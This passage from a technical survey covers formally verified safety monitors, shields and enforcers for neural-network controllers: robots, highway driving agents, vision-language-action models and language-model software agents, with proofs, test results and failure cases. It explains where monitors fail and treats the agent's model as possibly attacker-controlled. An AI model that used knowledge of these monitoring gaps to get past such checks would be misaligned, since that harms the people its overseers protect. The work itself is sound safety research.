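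VeriPhy then refines this model in several steps. Computers can't store arbitrary real numbers, so the first step replaces each number with an interval between two 32-bit integers that must contain the true value. A comparison can now be true, false or unknown, and the monitor uses the fallback unless the answer is definitely true. Bohrer and colleagues proved in Isabelle that every run of this version corresponds to a run with real numbers. The next step is a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has its own correctness proof, so the result also holds for the machine code. These steps form a chain of refinements like those in the first section, and the chain does not include the untrusted controller.

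The chain still depends on physics, so a second monitor checks the robot's physical behaviour. If the robot drives at speed v and t seconds have passed since the last decision, the distance must be at least v(ε − t), which is enough for the rest of the cycle. At 20 cm/s, after a tenth of a second, that is 2.4 centimetres. Checking against an exact prediction would cause constant false alarms, since no sensor matches the equations perfectly. The looser condition comes from the invariant in the safety proof and is sufficient for the proof.

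In tests on the real robot, one controller deliberately sped up close to the obstacle. The monitor intervened, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres away. When the obstacle itself moved towards the robot unexpectedly, the second monitor could report it, but no guarantee applied from then on. The program then leaves its verified loop and runs emergency code that nobody has proved correct. Even a stopped robot can't prevent something from hitting it. The guarantee also relies on correct sensor readings, but the robot's laser detects obstacles only about 94 per cent of the time. According to *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, later work rebuilt the method on hybrid games to make it more robust and to cover more kinds of model.

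### A safety net that did not fit the vehicle

The corridor robot was slow enough for a very simple model. In a more ambitious project by HRL Laboratories, a research company in California, a neural network was to steer a US Army research centre's off-road vehicle through a series of waypoints, each with a location, a heading and a maximum speed. In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues call a state safe if the vehicle can still reach the next waypoint within a given error.

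The vehicle has a minimum turning radius, so from some positions it can no longer reach the waypoint at the right angle. With the usual coordinates for position and velocity, the formulas for these positions were so large that software took hours even to try to simplify them. Kopylov and colleagues instead used the centres of the tightest left and right turns the vehicle could make from its current position. The safety condition then splits into three parts, each involving only two coordinates.

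Kopylov and colleagues proved two theorems in KeYmaera X. The first is that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state. The second is that a vehicle in a safe state either is at the waypoint or has a safe action available. Without the second theorem, the vehicle might reach a state where the monitor rejects every possible action. The proof took several months, and they believe it was the largest safety proof anyone had done in KeYmaera X.

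At first the condition was too strict in practice. The vehicle's existing route planner kept producing waypoints that counted as unreachable, so the researchers relaxed the condition and redid the proof. Results from a network trained to predict success suggest that the condition could be relaxed further, though nobody has proved this.

In a simulator with simplified physics, the network reached over 99 per cent of randomly chosen reachable waypoints, and the monitor worked as intended. The real vehicle was less responsive and less accurate than the simulated one. HRL retrained the network in a more realistic simulator, and the network then followed paths more closely than the existing controller. Testers compared the network to a student driver and the existing controller to a robot.

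Retraining solved the problem for the network, but the monitor needs a new proof. Its existing proof is about a single point that can change its steering instantly on flat ground, and the real vehicle behaves too differently for the result to apply. The new proof would have to be about a vehicle with wheels, friction and delayed steering, and Kopylov and colleagues think this is probably too hard for their largely manual method.

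## What happened when several methods were tried on one highway-driving task?

Researchers usually demonstrate these methods on their own examples, which makes the results hard to compare. ABZ, a conference on B, Event-B and related methods, set a common problem for its June 2025 meeting. The task was to keep a car safe on a simulated highway while a neural network trained by trial and error drove it. The proceedings, *Rigorous State-Based Methods* (edited by Leuschel and Ishikawa, 2025), contain five case study papers.

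### The task

The simulator is highway-env, which researchers use to train driving agents. Once a second, the controller receives the position and speed of its own car and of up to four cars ahead within 200 metres. It then chooses to accelerate, hold its speed or brake. On a road with several lanes, it may also change lanes. The main safety requirement is that the car never collides with another.

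The organisers supplied trained agents for single-lane and multi-lane driving. They had trained them with deep Q-learning, in which a network learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The *base* agent was penalised for collisions and rewarded for driving fast and keeping right. The *adversarial* agent was rewarded for collisions, speed and frequent lane changes, which makes it a stress test for any safeguard.

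### A theorem about two cars

Prebet and colleagues modelled the single lane in dL with two cars, the controlled car and one other. The other car may accelerate or brake at any rate within fixed limits and change that rate at any moment. The controlled car makes a decision at least once every T seconds, though not necessarily at regular intervals. Its brakes always deliver a deceleration between b and B, where B is also the hardest the other car can brake. Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit, and each has length L.

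Suppose the controlled car is behind, at position x with speed v, and the other car is at position x₀ with speed v₀. The theorem requires that the cars start at least L apart and that

x + v²/(2b) + L < x₀ + v₀²/(2B).

The left side is the point where the controlled car would stop with its brakes at their weakest, plus one car length. The right side is where the other car would stop in an emergency. If both conditions hold at the start and the controller stays within the envelope, the cars never collide, however long the journey.

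With b = 4 m/s², B = 8 m/s² and both cars at 20 m/s, the gap between the bumpers has to be more than 25 metres, as in the pull-over model. Unlike in that model, the car ahead may brake as hard as it can at any time.

The envelope always permits braking. It permits other actions only if the car could still stop in time by braking at the next decision, up to T seconds later. With T = 1 and the numbers above, holding a constant speed requires a gap of more than 45 metres, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires more than 56.5 metres.

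When the controlled car is in front, the other car might accelerate into it, and the fallback is to accelerate away. Prebet and colleagues reused the same idea by describing the road from the viewpoint of an observer travelling at the speed limit. To this observer, both cars seem to roll backwards, and a car that accelerates to the speed limit seems to brake to a standstill.

### From an acceleration to three numbers

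The theorem is about a controller that picks an acceleration, but the network outputs three numbers, one each for braking, holding and accelerating. The surrounding software carries out the action with the largest number, choosing the slower action in a tie. Prebet and colleagues therefore wrote a second controller that picks three arbitrary numbers, converts them to an action in the same way, and continues only if the envelope permits that action.

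They then proved that the model with this controller refines the original model. The original has no variables for the three numbers and so can never change them, which would make a strict refinement claim false for an uninteresting reason. They got around this by letting it set the three numbers arbitrarily first:

model(network-shaped) ≤ (y₁ := ∗; y₂ := ∗; y₃ := ∗; model(general)).

With this refinement, the collision theorem carries over with almost no extra work. KeYmaera X checks all eight proofs in the study in about three minutes.

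The network-shaped controller still contains the envelope's test, but a trained network computes its three numbers without such a test. ModelPlex turns the test into a formula that specifies which outputs are safe in which states. At first the formula also included quantities that the network doesn't receive, such as clock readings. Prebet and colleagues proved that a simpler formula without them is equivalent, as long as the surrounding software carries out the chosen action correctly.

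They used this formula in three ways. NCubeV, the verifier from the section on VerSAILLE, searched all states in the invariant for one where the network picks a forbidden action. While the car drove, a monitor checked each action and replaced any forbidden one with braking. A shield chose the permitted action that the network ranked highest. The monitor followed VeriPhy's design but ran as an ordinary Python program, without VeriPhy's proof down to machine code.

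### A brake that speeds the car up

None of this applied to the supplied agents, because their actions didn't match the written specification. In the specification, braking slows the car. In the simulator's configuration, the action lowered a target speed by 5 m/s, and a simple controller then moved the actual speed towards the target. If a car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "brake" would lower the target to 15 and the car would speed up to reach it. The "faster" action could slow the car in the same way.

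Prebet and colleagues found this by inspecting the agents by hand. They switched the simulator to a setting in which actions determine the acceleration directly, and trained a new network with two layers of 256 neurons. The new setting had a pitfall too. It takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, and if a developer supplies three values, the simulator interpolates between the first two without a warning. A developer who listed braking, holding speed and accelerating in that order would get a car that can't accelerate.

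### The first network

They tested the new network in ordinary traffic and in a harsher environment, where the car ahead makes an emergency stop and the controlled car's brakes work only at their weakest. Each row of the table covers 1,000 runs per environment, all starting inside the invariant. The figures for ordinary traffic are the ones Prebet and colleagues presented at the conference.

| Controller | Mean reward, ordinary traffic | Crashes | Mean reward, emergency stop ahead | Crashes |
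|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 17.63 | 0 | 5.44 | 996 |
| Network with monitor | 16.72 | 0 | 16.47 | 0 |
| Network with shield | 17.63 | 0 | 16.47 | 0 |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5 per cent and the shield did not reduce it. If the network proposes to accelerate and that would violate the formula, the monitor always brakes, but the shield can hold the speed if there is room. The shielded car held its speed in 6.3 per cent of all steps, and the monitored car never did.

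For the network alone, the 1,000 clean runs in ordinary traffic were misleading. NCubeV spent 3.6 hours on the case with two cars and returned 14,917 regions of states in which the network picks a forbidden action. Prebet and colleagues then started simulations from representative states in these regions. They found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all avoidable by braking, and 3,593 crashes with an emergency stop ahead.

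The network probably hadn't learned to brake in time because it had seldom needed to. In highway-env, the other cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers designed to study congestion and which hardly ever makes cars brake hard. The simulator also always gave the controlled car full braking power, although the specification allows for less. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator draws its starting positions from a small part of the permitted range.

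The zeros for the monitor and the shield are also test results, because the theorem behind the formula is about the dL model, and the simulator deviates from that model. The shield normally checks actions only while the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In early experiments they deviated so much that this rule would have turned the shield off in most states. Prebet and colleagues relaxed the rule so that the shield checked only whether the current state was inside the invariant. Even then, they had to widen the speed limits in the check because the simulator occasionally produced speeds outside the permitted range.

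### A second network with no crashes in testing

They next tried to train a network that would pass verification. About 80 per cent of the training runs now started inside the invariant, and each of the other cars had a 15 per cent chance of starting an emergency stop in every control round. The network was much smaller, with two layers of 16 neurons, because verification time grows exponentially with network size. To make the task easier, they also assumed that the brakes always deliver exactly 5 m/s².

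In 1,000 runs with an emergency stop ahead, the new network didn't crash, and its mean reward was 16.08. By the formula for test drives in the section on contracts, the absence of crashes gives 95 per cent confidence that at least 99.7 per cent of such runs are crash-free.

Verification took 1.9 hours and found 11,059 counterexample regions. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 with an emergency stop ahead. The verification covered up to four other cars, on the assumption that each additional one drives faster than the car behind it.

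Both results can be right because they cover different starting states. The test runs began in states that the simulator tends to produce, and the 99.7 per cent applies only to those. The verifier searched every state in the invariant, including some that this network might never reach from an ordinary start. But the theorem guarantees safety for a car starting in any of them, and a car that starts in one of the bad states does crash in the simulator when it could have braked.

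The drop from 14,917 regions to 11,059 doesn't show progress, because the number of regions doesn't measure how much of the state space is dangerous. The same neurons stay on throughout a region, so a network with 32 neurons divides the state space into far fewer pieces than one with 512. The two searches also covered different numbers of cars.

### Crashes that the theorem rules out

To check whether braking would have prevented the second network's crashes, Prebet and colleagues replayed them with a car that braked as hard as it could. The car still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and in 40 with an emergency stop ahead. These crashes seemed to contradict the team's proof that braking keeps the car safe from any state in the invariant.

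The cause was the simulator's use of Euler's method, which advances time in small steps and treats speed as constant within each step, whereas cars in the dL model move continuously. If the simulator uses the speed from the start of each step and takes ten steps per second, a car braking from 20 m/s at 5 m/s² stops after 41 metres instead of 40. A car ahead braking from 10 m/s at the same rate stops after 10.5 metres instead of 10. The final gap is therefore half a metre too small, and a car that should stop 30 centimetres short hits the car in front. With 100 steps per second, the error shrinks to 5 centimetres.

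With finer steps, the braking car no longer crashed, but almost all the crashes caused by the network remained. The network's faults were therefore real, but a few hundred other crashes would have been wrongly counted as faults without a theorem to contradict them.

Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env in its current form is not a reliable basis for training safe driving networks. Where the model and the simulator disagreed, they treated the model as correct because the specification supported it. They add that a specification won't always support the model, and that other projects may have no document that settles such disagreements. A real car would differ from both the model and the simulator, and they did not compare either with one.

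### Enforcing a rule with Asmeta

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, used the supplied agents unchanged and placed an *enforcer* between agent and car. The enforcer, which runs alongside the simulator, is an abstract state machine, a set of if-then rules that change the machine's state. Its main rule replaces the agent's action with "slower" whenever the gap to the car ahead is at most the distance that responsibility-sensitive safety requires. An optional rule speeds the car up when the gap is much larger than required, for example 70 per cent larger. On a three-lane highway, another rule moves the car into the lane on its right when that lane is free.

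A model checker proved that the enforcer follows its rules, for example that a gap below the safe distance always leads to "slower". These properties don't describe how cars move, so proving them doesn't establish that the cars never collide.

The main rule is nevertheless close to one that has been proved safe. It uses the same distance that the dL envelope requires for accelerating, 56.5 metres in the example above. The enforcer is stricter, because at 50 metres it brakes, while the envelope would still let the car hold its speed. In a single lane, the rule should refine the envelope, provided that the enforcer can detect the car ahead and that "slower" means braking. But with the configuration that Prebet and colleagues found in the supplied agents, "slower" can mean accelerating, and checking the enforcer's rules would not reveal this.

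Bombarda and colleagues ran 24 configurations 50 times each, for up to 100 simulated seconds per run. Without the enforcer, 210 of 400 runs ended in a crash, compared with 1 of 800 with it. The adversarial agent caused 200 of the 210 crashes, because it crashed in every run without the enforcer. The base agent caused the other 10, all in its 100 three-lane runs, and never crashed in one lane.

The one crash with the enforcer happened on a three-lane highway. The controller sees only the four closest cars ahead, and all four can be in other lanes. The nearest car in the agent's own lane came into view only as the agent overtook another car. The agent made only one decision per second, so it was too late to stop. With two decisions per second, no such crash occurred in 100 runs, though Bombarda and colleagues acknowledge that rare failures remain possible.

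The enforcer's strictest setting shows that a car can avoid crashes and still be useless. It always assumes that the car is driving at top speed and that the car ahead is standing still. With the base agent in one lane, the car covered an average of 80 metres in 100 seconds. It dropped so far back that no other car was in sight. The enforcer then switched off, leaving control to the base agent, which slows to a stop on an empty road. With the normal safe distance and the rule for speeding up, the car covered 1.44 kilometres, compared with 0.97 for the agent alone.

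### Robustness with Stark

In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) studied how well a controller copes with disturbances. They used Stark, a tool for systems that operate under uncertainty, and modelled one car as a Stark agent and the others as its environment. A requirement might be that the car still keeps its distance when its speed readings are disturbed for a few seconds. They checked such requirements by *statistical model checking*, which uses many simulated runs to estimate whether a formula holds.

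The result is an estimate, like those from test drives, but the formula specifies exactly which disturbances it covers. Betancourt and Castiglioni used their own controller in this analysis, not a trained network. They discuss applying Stark to the trained agents as a further use.

### Testing a shield with a bad driver

The competition task grew out of earlier experiments at the University of Düsseldorf. Vu shielded agents on a three-lane highway with a B model, using the method described in the section on cameras. The first shield used fixed distances, such as a minimum of 40 metres of clear road for accelerating. It raised the share of runs without a crash from 45.4 to 91.8 per cent for an agent with the simulator's default rewards, and from 78.5 to 97.4 per cent for one with a higher penalty for collisions.

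Vu replayed the more cautious agent's remaining crashes and found that in almost all of them the car was braking behind a slower car. The simulator's lowest target speed was 20 m/s, so braking had no effect below that. With a slightly lower minimum, the car failed in a different way, sometimes falling behind all the others and driving on alone.

Vu then trained new agents with target speeds from 0 to 40 m/s and a larger reward for speed. Michael Leuschel wrote a second shield that computes the safe distance from the cars' speeds, using the same formula as the Asmeta enforcer. The table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash, out of 1,000 for the first two agents.

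| Agent | No shield | Fixed distances | Computed distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 7.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Higher penalty | 2.0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.5% | 76.1% | 1.3% |

The shield with fixed distances fails in three runs out of four when the adversarial agent is driving. A developer who saw only the first two rows might conclude that both shields are nearly perfect. The results of a shield test always depend on the agent as well as the shield, and a cautious agent rarely reaches the states in which the shield matters. Even the adversarial agent covers only the kinds of bad driving that its training produced.

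The dL theorem needs no such agent, because it covers every controller whose actions satisfy the formula. But it covers only a single lane with one other car. Vu describes the results for the computed distances as validation, not a complete proof. A proof for three lanes would need more than a better formula for the gap ahead, because when other cars surround the controlled car, it may have no action that keeps a safe distance from all of them. A three-lane theorem would have to exclude such situations from the start or assume that the neighbouring drivers leave some room.

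## How much can be guaranteed for robots run by large pretrained models?

The highway agents received only a few positions and speeds. A robot that tidies a kitchen on request must interpret camera images and spoken instructions, and its network is usually far too large to verify. Developers can still guarantee some of its behaviour if the safety requirement concerns a few measurable quantities and a small, checkable component makes the final choice of action.

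### From pictures and words to movements

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs commands for the robot's motors. Developers usually start from a model already trained on large collections of pictures and text, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) traces the approach to RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Google's current model can control a humanoid's whole body. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a humanoid that picks up a watering can, walks to some shelves and puts the can in a bin.

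*ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest such model in this comparison. A pretrained model with 552 billion parameters turns the images and the instruction into a long series of numbers. A second network, the action head, takes four steps to turn random noise into a sequence of 16 movements. In one set of simulated tasks, the robot carries out eight of these movements before it requests a new sequence.

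Most models of this kind use a much smaller pretrained part, often with about 2 billion parameters. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026), another robot-control model, has 7 billion. The largest network in the 2026 verification competition had 138 million, and verifiers only had to consider changes to given photos. One of the competition's problem sets uses vision transformers that are closer in design to these robot models but have at most 76,000 parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the transformers' makers also reduced the number of layers and replaced a standard component to make verification easier.

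The inputs are an even bigger obstacle than the parameters. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has 196,608 values, far too many for a verifier to split their ranges into pieces. A verifier would also have to cover every instruction and, for a model like ScaleVLA, all the random noise the action head might start from.

Developers have good reasons to make these models larger. When Yu and colleagues changed the objects or surroundings in simulated tasks, their large model succeeded in 45.1 per cent of attempts, compared with at most 31.3 per cent for versions with 2 to 32 billion parameters. A real robot plugged in a charger in 9 of 10 attempts with the large model and 4 of 10 with a small one. Even general-purpose models can now control robots. Williams reports in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra painted a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge with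 a cheap robot arm.

### A small network that picks the action

FEARL, a design by Corsi and colleagues, splits the policy into a large model and a small network. The large model summarises the images and the instruction in a short list of numbers z, called the *context*. The small network picks the action using z and readings s from simple sensors. A function at the large model's output keeps every number in z between −1 and 1, so the small network's inputs have known limits.

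In the indoor task, a wheeled robot called Stretch has to drive to a coloured area without hitting anything. In one version, the context consists of 16 numbers from a vision-language-action model with about 256 million parameters. The sensor readings are 11 distances from a laser scanner that covers the half-circle in front of the robot. The small network has two layers of 32 neurons, or about 2,000 parameters in all, and chooses between turning left, turning right and driving forward. Five rules restrict this choice:

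| Obstacle within 20 cm | Forbidden actions |
|---|---|
| left (rays 1–3) | turn left, forward |
| front left (rays 4–5) | turn left, forward |
| ahead (rays 5–7) | forward |
| front right (rays 7–8) | turn right, forward |
| right (rays 9–11) | turn right, forward |

Write R for the sensor readings to which a rule applies and U for the actions it forbids. The small network g has to satisfy

s ∈ R ⇒ g(s, z) ∉ U for every z ∈ [−1, 1]¹⁶.

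Because the guarantee holds for every z, the proof does not depend on the large model. If that model confuses the red area with the green one, the robot drives to the wrong place but still obeys the rules. In refinement terms, z is an open choice, like the arbitrary velocity v := ∗ in the hybrid program, and the small network has to stay inside the envelope whatever z the large model chooses.

The rules are simple conditions on readings, so they can miss an obstacle that sits between two rays. Neighbouring rays are 18 degrees apart, which leaves about 6 centimetres between them at a distance of 20 centimetres, enough room for a chair leg. The rules also forbid all three of the robot's actions when obstacles are close on both sides, so the network breaks a rule whatever it picks, and a shield has no permitted action to substitute. Adding a fourth action, standing still, would solve this.

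### Certified and uncertified regions

Training doesn't make the small network obey the rules everywhere, so Corsi and colleagues divide its inputs into two regions. In the *certified* region, the verifier ε-ProVe has found that the network obeys the rules, so the robot carries out the network's choices directly. In the *uncertified* region, a shield checks each action and replaces those that break a rule.

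The certificate is statistical because ε-ProVe relies on randomly sampled points. For the simulated tasks, the researchers set ε-ProVe so that, with 99.99 per cent confidence, at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region contains violations. This guarantee is weaker than the fifth hypothesis of VerSAILLE's theorem, which requires a verifier that never misses a counterexample. The shield is also switched off wherever these remaining violations would occur.

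Three bounds describe the consequences. Let c be the certified share of the input space, ρ the permitted share of violations in it, and T the number of steps. The robot doesn't visit all inputs equally often, so let k be the largest factor by which it visits any of them more often than under a uniform spread. Then, at the stated confidence for the first bound:

- violations occur in at most ρkc of all steps;
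- the shield is active in at most k(1 − c) of all steps;
- shielding costs at most Tk(1 − c) times the highest possible reward for an episode.

In one version of the indoor task, c is 78.9 per cent. If the robot visited all inputs equally often, k would be 1, and violations could occur in at most 0.4 per cent of steps. But a robot that spends its time evenly in a hundredth of the input space has k = 100, which raises the limit to 39 per cent. The bound on lost reward is uninformative even with k = 1, because an episode can last 500 steps and the bound therefore permits a loss of more than 100 times the highest possible reward. The formulas show that a larger certified region helps, all else being equal, but the actual loss has to be measured.

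The certified share can also make a network look safer than it is. In the outdoor task, a four-legged robot must not walk further outwards when it is within 2 metres of the edge of a 16-metre square. No action is forbidden in three quarters of the input space, so any network counts as safe there. A network that always walked forward would eventually leave the square, yet it would be safe in 87.5 per cent of the input space, more than the 82.7 per cent that ε-ProVe certified for the trained network.

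For rules this simple, the shield could check every step with almost no extra computation, which would remove the statistical gap. Corsi and colleagues have harder cases in mind, in which actions are continuous and finding a safe replacement takes too long. They also want to know before deployment where the shield might change the robot's behaviour, which they can't learn from the shield alone.

### Simulated and real trials

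In the third simulated task, a simple two-dimensional test, a disc must reach a target without leaving a square. The table gives the results for all three tasks, with two versions of the large model for the indoor task. Overrides are steps in which the shield replaced the action.

| Task | Certified | Success without / with shield | Violations without / with shield | Overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
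| Disc in a square | 99.4% | 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom model | 78.9% | 73.1% / 71.3% | 1.3% / 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, vision-language-action model | 91.2% | 80.1% / 68.2% | 2.7% / 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% / 87.2% | 1.6% / 0% | 0.74% |

The shield prevented all violations, and in three of the four cases it reduced success only slightly. With the vision-language-action model, success fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield replaced only about one action in 90. A replacement action only has to be safe, and it may leave the robot in a position from which it can no longer find its way. This version had a larger certified region than the other indoor version but a much larger drop in success, so the certified share was a poor predictor of how much shielding would reduce success.

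Corsi and colleagues then put a version of the indoor policy on a real Stretch robot, without further training. The robot reached its goal in 11 of 18 attempts whether the shield was on or off. It never hit anything with the shield on, but collided in 5 attempts with it off. By the formula for test drives, 18 attempts without a collision show only that at least 85 per cent of attempts are collision-free, at 95 per cent confidence.

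In one attempt, the tracking system reported the wrong position, and the robot lost its way but still avoided the obstacles. An error in the laser readings would have been more serious. The software reduces the scanner's 1,080 measurements to 11 numbers, and when a direction has no valid measurement, the software enters 3 metres, the value for open space. A glass door that returns no signal would therefore count as open space, and the shield would let the robot drive into it.

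### Checks that are themselves learned

Many failures of a robot arm, such as a poor grip on a cup, are hard to express as rules about sensor readings. Some developers therefore train another network to recognise bad actions. In *Pre-VLA*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) add such a network to a vision-language-action model that proposes five movements at a time. The checking network receives the images, the instruction, the robot's state and the proposed movements, and estimates whether the proposal is good. If the estimate is too low, the model must propose another five.

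On simulated tasks, this raised the average success rate from 30.8 to 37.6 per cent. In a separate test, the checking network rejected 98 per cent of the bad proposals and about 5 per cent of the good ones. A proposal counted as bad if it got a low score from another trained network, which predicts future reward, not if it broke a written safety rule.

The remaining 2 per cent add up over a long task. If one proposal in five is bad, as in the test data, about 0.5 per cent of accepted proposals are bad. If the errors are independent, a task with 50 accepted proposals then has a 23 per cent chance of including at least one bad one. The check is also off for the first 20 steps. After five rejections, the robot carries out the proposal with the best predicted outcome, even though the check has rejected it. This keeps the robot from getting stuck, but it means that no safety property can be guaranteed.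 *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that run-time assurance needs a backup as well as an alarm.

Some methods use a learned judge only during training. In *ShieldVLA* (2026), a vision-language model scores situations for safety, and a smaller network learns from these scores. The robot doesn't need the vision-language model after training, but the smaller network may have learned that model's mistakes.

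Other methods combine learned recognition with a formula. A *control barrier function* B is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the version that *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) describes, each step has to satisfy

B(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × B(current state),

where γ is at most 1. Suppose a gripper must stay at least 5 centimetres from a vase and is now 25 centimetres away. B is the spare distance, 20 centimetres. With γ = 0.2, the gripper must leave at least 16 centimetres of it after the next step and 12.8 after the one after that, so it never reaches the limit. A filter called AEGIS corrects a robot's actions with such a function. But as *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains, AEGIS first has to identify the objects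 that need protection. If it overlooks the vase, the formula contains no vase, and the gripper may knock it over without violating anything.

*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, a research agenda from October 2026, recommends a Simplex architecture, which keeps learned judgement out of the final decision. The agenda calls the verification of unrestricted general-purpose models a "grand challenge" and argues that safe deployment shouldn't have to wait for it. It advises developers to verify small components and the interfaces between them instead. It also calls for interfaces whose contents have a stated meaning, such as objects with positions and uncertainties. FEARL verifies only the small network, as the agenda advises, but most of its contexts are lists of learned numbers without a stated meaning.

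### Knives, hot pans and chemicals

Unexplained numbers are acceptable for avoiding walls, because the proof holds whatever their values are, but they become a problem when safety depends on what the robot is holding or who is standing in front of it.

Suppose a robot arm is about to hand a small child either a toy or a knife of the same size. The range readings are the same in both cases, and only the context z differs. A rule that must hold for every z therefore has to permit both handovers or forbid both. To forbid only the knife handover, the rule would have to refer to the part of z that represents "knife", and its safety would then depend on whether the large model recognises knives. Corsi and colleagues acknowledge this limit with the example of a glass that shouldn't stand near the edge of a table.

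In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested pairs of tasks like these on a real arm, with a soft mannequin in place of the child. They had trained a vision-language-action model only on harmless tasks. The table gives the share of attempts that the robot completed for three of the five kinds of task, and the average across all five. *Refusal training* added examples in which the robot backs away from a dangerous instruction.

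| Task | Harmless / dangerous, before refusal training | Harmless / dangerous, after refusal training |
|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% / 82% | 83% / 0% |
| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% / 25% | 33% / 1% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% / 17% | 31% / 1% |
| Average of all five | 46.0% / 39.6% | 47.4% / 0.4% |

Before refusal training, the robot completed dangerous tasks almost as often as harmless ones, and some of the difference was probably due to clumsiness. In simulation, the same model completed 33 per cent of the dangerous tasks but got as far as nearly completing 61 per cent. A robot can therefore seem careful when it is only clumsy. More practice on harmless tasks made all four models in the study more dangerous.

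Refusal training worked very well on these tasks, but the evidence comes from tests that covered only the kinds of danger the researchers had thought of. In simulation, most of the remaining failures involved pairs that look alike, including objects for a baby. Chen and colleagues also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could stop the arm. The judge detected every electrical and fire hazard in the test, but only 73 per cent of the chemical hazards and none of the threats to property, such as throwing away valuables. It also raised a false alarm in a third of the harmless scenes in the fire category.

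Developers can sometimes replace a requirement about meaning with a stricter one about measurements. A monitor can't detect children with a heat sensor in the gripper, but it could forbid the robot to let go of anything above 45°C except over the stove. This would keep the robot from handing a hot pan to a child, but also from handing one to the cook. Similarly, a factory could put radio tags on all containers of dangerous chemicals, and the monitor could forbid tilting a tagged container except over a marked basin. The proof would then depend on the tags being right.

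This works in a factory with a known list of containers, but much less well in a home. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes the common-sense limits on what a robot may do around people as "innumerable". It treats them separately from collision avoidance, which it assigns to low-level safety systems. An engineer can write a stricter rule for each hazard on a list, but the list will be incomplete, and every rule rules out some useful actions.

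### When standing still is not safe

Most of the guarantees so far rely on a simple fallback, usually stopping. Chen and colleagues' judge, for example, makes the arm hold its position. The arm has to stop before the dangerous part of the task begins, because if it freezes while pouring a chemical, the chemical keeps flowing. *Towards Safe World Models* therefore treats a safe stop as a goal that the robot has to reach, which can take more than cancelling the current action.

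For a walking robot, stopping is itself a difficult manoeuvre. A simplified model treats the robot as a weight at height h above a single foot on flat ground. Let x be the weight's horizontal distance in front of the foot and v its speed. Gravity accelerates the weight away from the foot at ω²x, where ω = √(9.81/h). The quantity

q = x + v/ω

then grows at the rate ωq. If the robot could put its foot down at distance q right away, the weight would come to rest above it. Until the robot does so, this point moves further away. For h = 1 metre, ω is about 3.1 per second, and q doubles every 0.22 seconds.

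Suppose the robot walks at 0.7 metres per second and its weight is directly above the foot. Then q is 22 centimetres, which is beyond its toes, so the robot will fall if it freezes instead of taking another step. If that step takes 0.3 seconds, q grows to 57 centimetres, which is just within reach for a robot that can step 60 centimetres ahead. At 0.8 metres per second, q would grow to 65 centimetres, and one step would no longer be enough.

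A monitor could in principle use such a calculation to keep the robot in states from which it can still stop. SOTER's second condition requires this of any fallback. But the proof would have to cover the real robot's legs and arms, the floor's grip and anything lying where the foot needs to land. The fallback would also be a balance controller, which is often a trained network itself.

The large model is also too slow for this job. Yu and colleagues' model, which they tested on arms and hands, took 0.38 seconds to return each sequence of movements to the real robot, and q more than triples in that time. Developers therefore often leave balance to a faster, lower-level controller. In Corsi and colleagues' four-legged robot, this controller is a trained network that updates the joints every 0.02 seconds. They assume that it completes every movement the small network picks, so their certificate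 for the outdoor task covers where the robot tries to go but not whether it stays on its feet.

Humanoids that work near people face both problems at once. Parada says the reasoning model that accompanies Gemini Robotics 2 can detect people nearby and stop the robot safely if they come too close. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* describes this kind of feature as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". A guarantee would require a sensor that reliably detects people without the large model, and a proof that the robot can stop from any stride without falling on them.

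## Can refinement bound what a software agent does?

Guarantees are easier to make for *software agents*, in which a language model reads files, calls other programs or spends money to complete a task, than for walking robots. A robot falls over if it freezes, but a program can usually refuse a request without causing harm. The model only outputs text, and ordinary software called an *agent framework* turns that text into actions. Developers can therefore ignore how the model works and prove that the framework never carries out a forbidden action.

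Moon and Varshney (2026) proved this for PocketFlow, a framework of about 100 lines, in *Containment Verification*. In PocketFlow, a developer describes a task as a graph of steps connected by arrows labeled with action names. After each step, PocketFlow follows the arrow that matches the action the step returned. Larger frameworks such as LangChain have a similar loop at their core.

### A model that may return any action

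The proof is in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Dafny lets a programmer declare a procedure without a body. The verifier can then use only the type of the procedure's result, so it must allow for every value of that type. Moon and Varshney represent the language model as such a procedure, with a result of type Action. The procedure plays the same role as v := ∗ in the hybrid program for the car. The proof still holds if someone retrains the model or an attacker takes control of it, because the result is still some value of type Action.

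Other researchers have had the same idea. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes work that treats the model as an arbitrary source of actions inside a finite state machine. *Lean4Agent* (2026) models an agent's workflow in Lean and verifies it before deployment, under stated assumptions.

### The refinement proof

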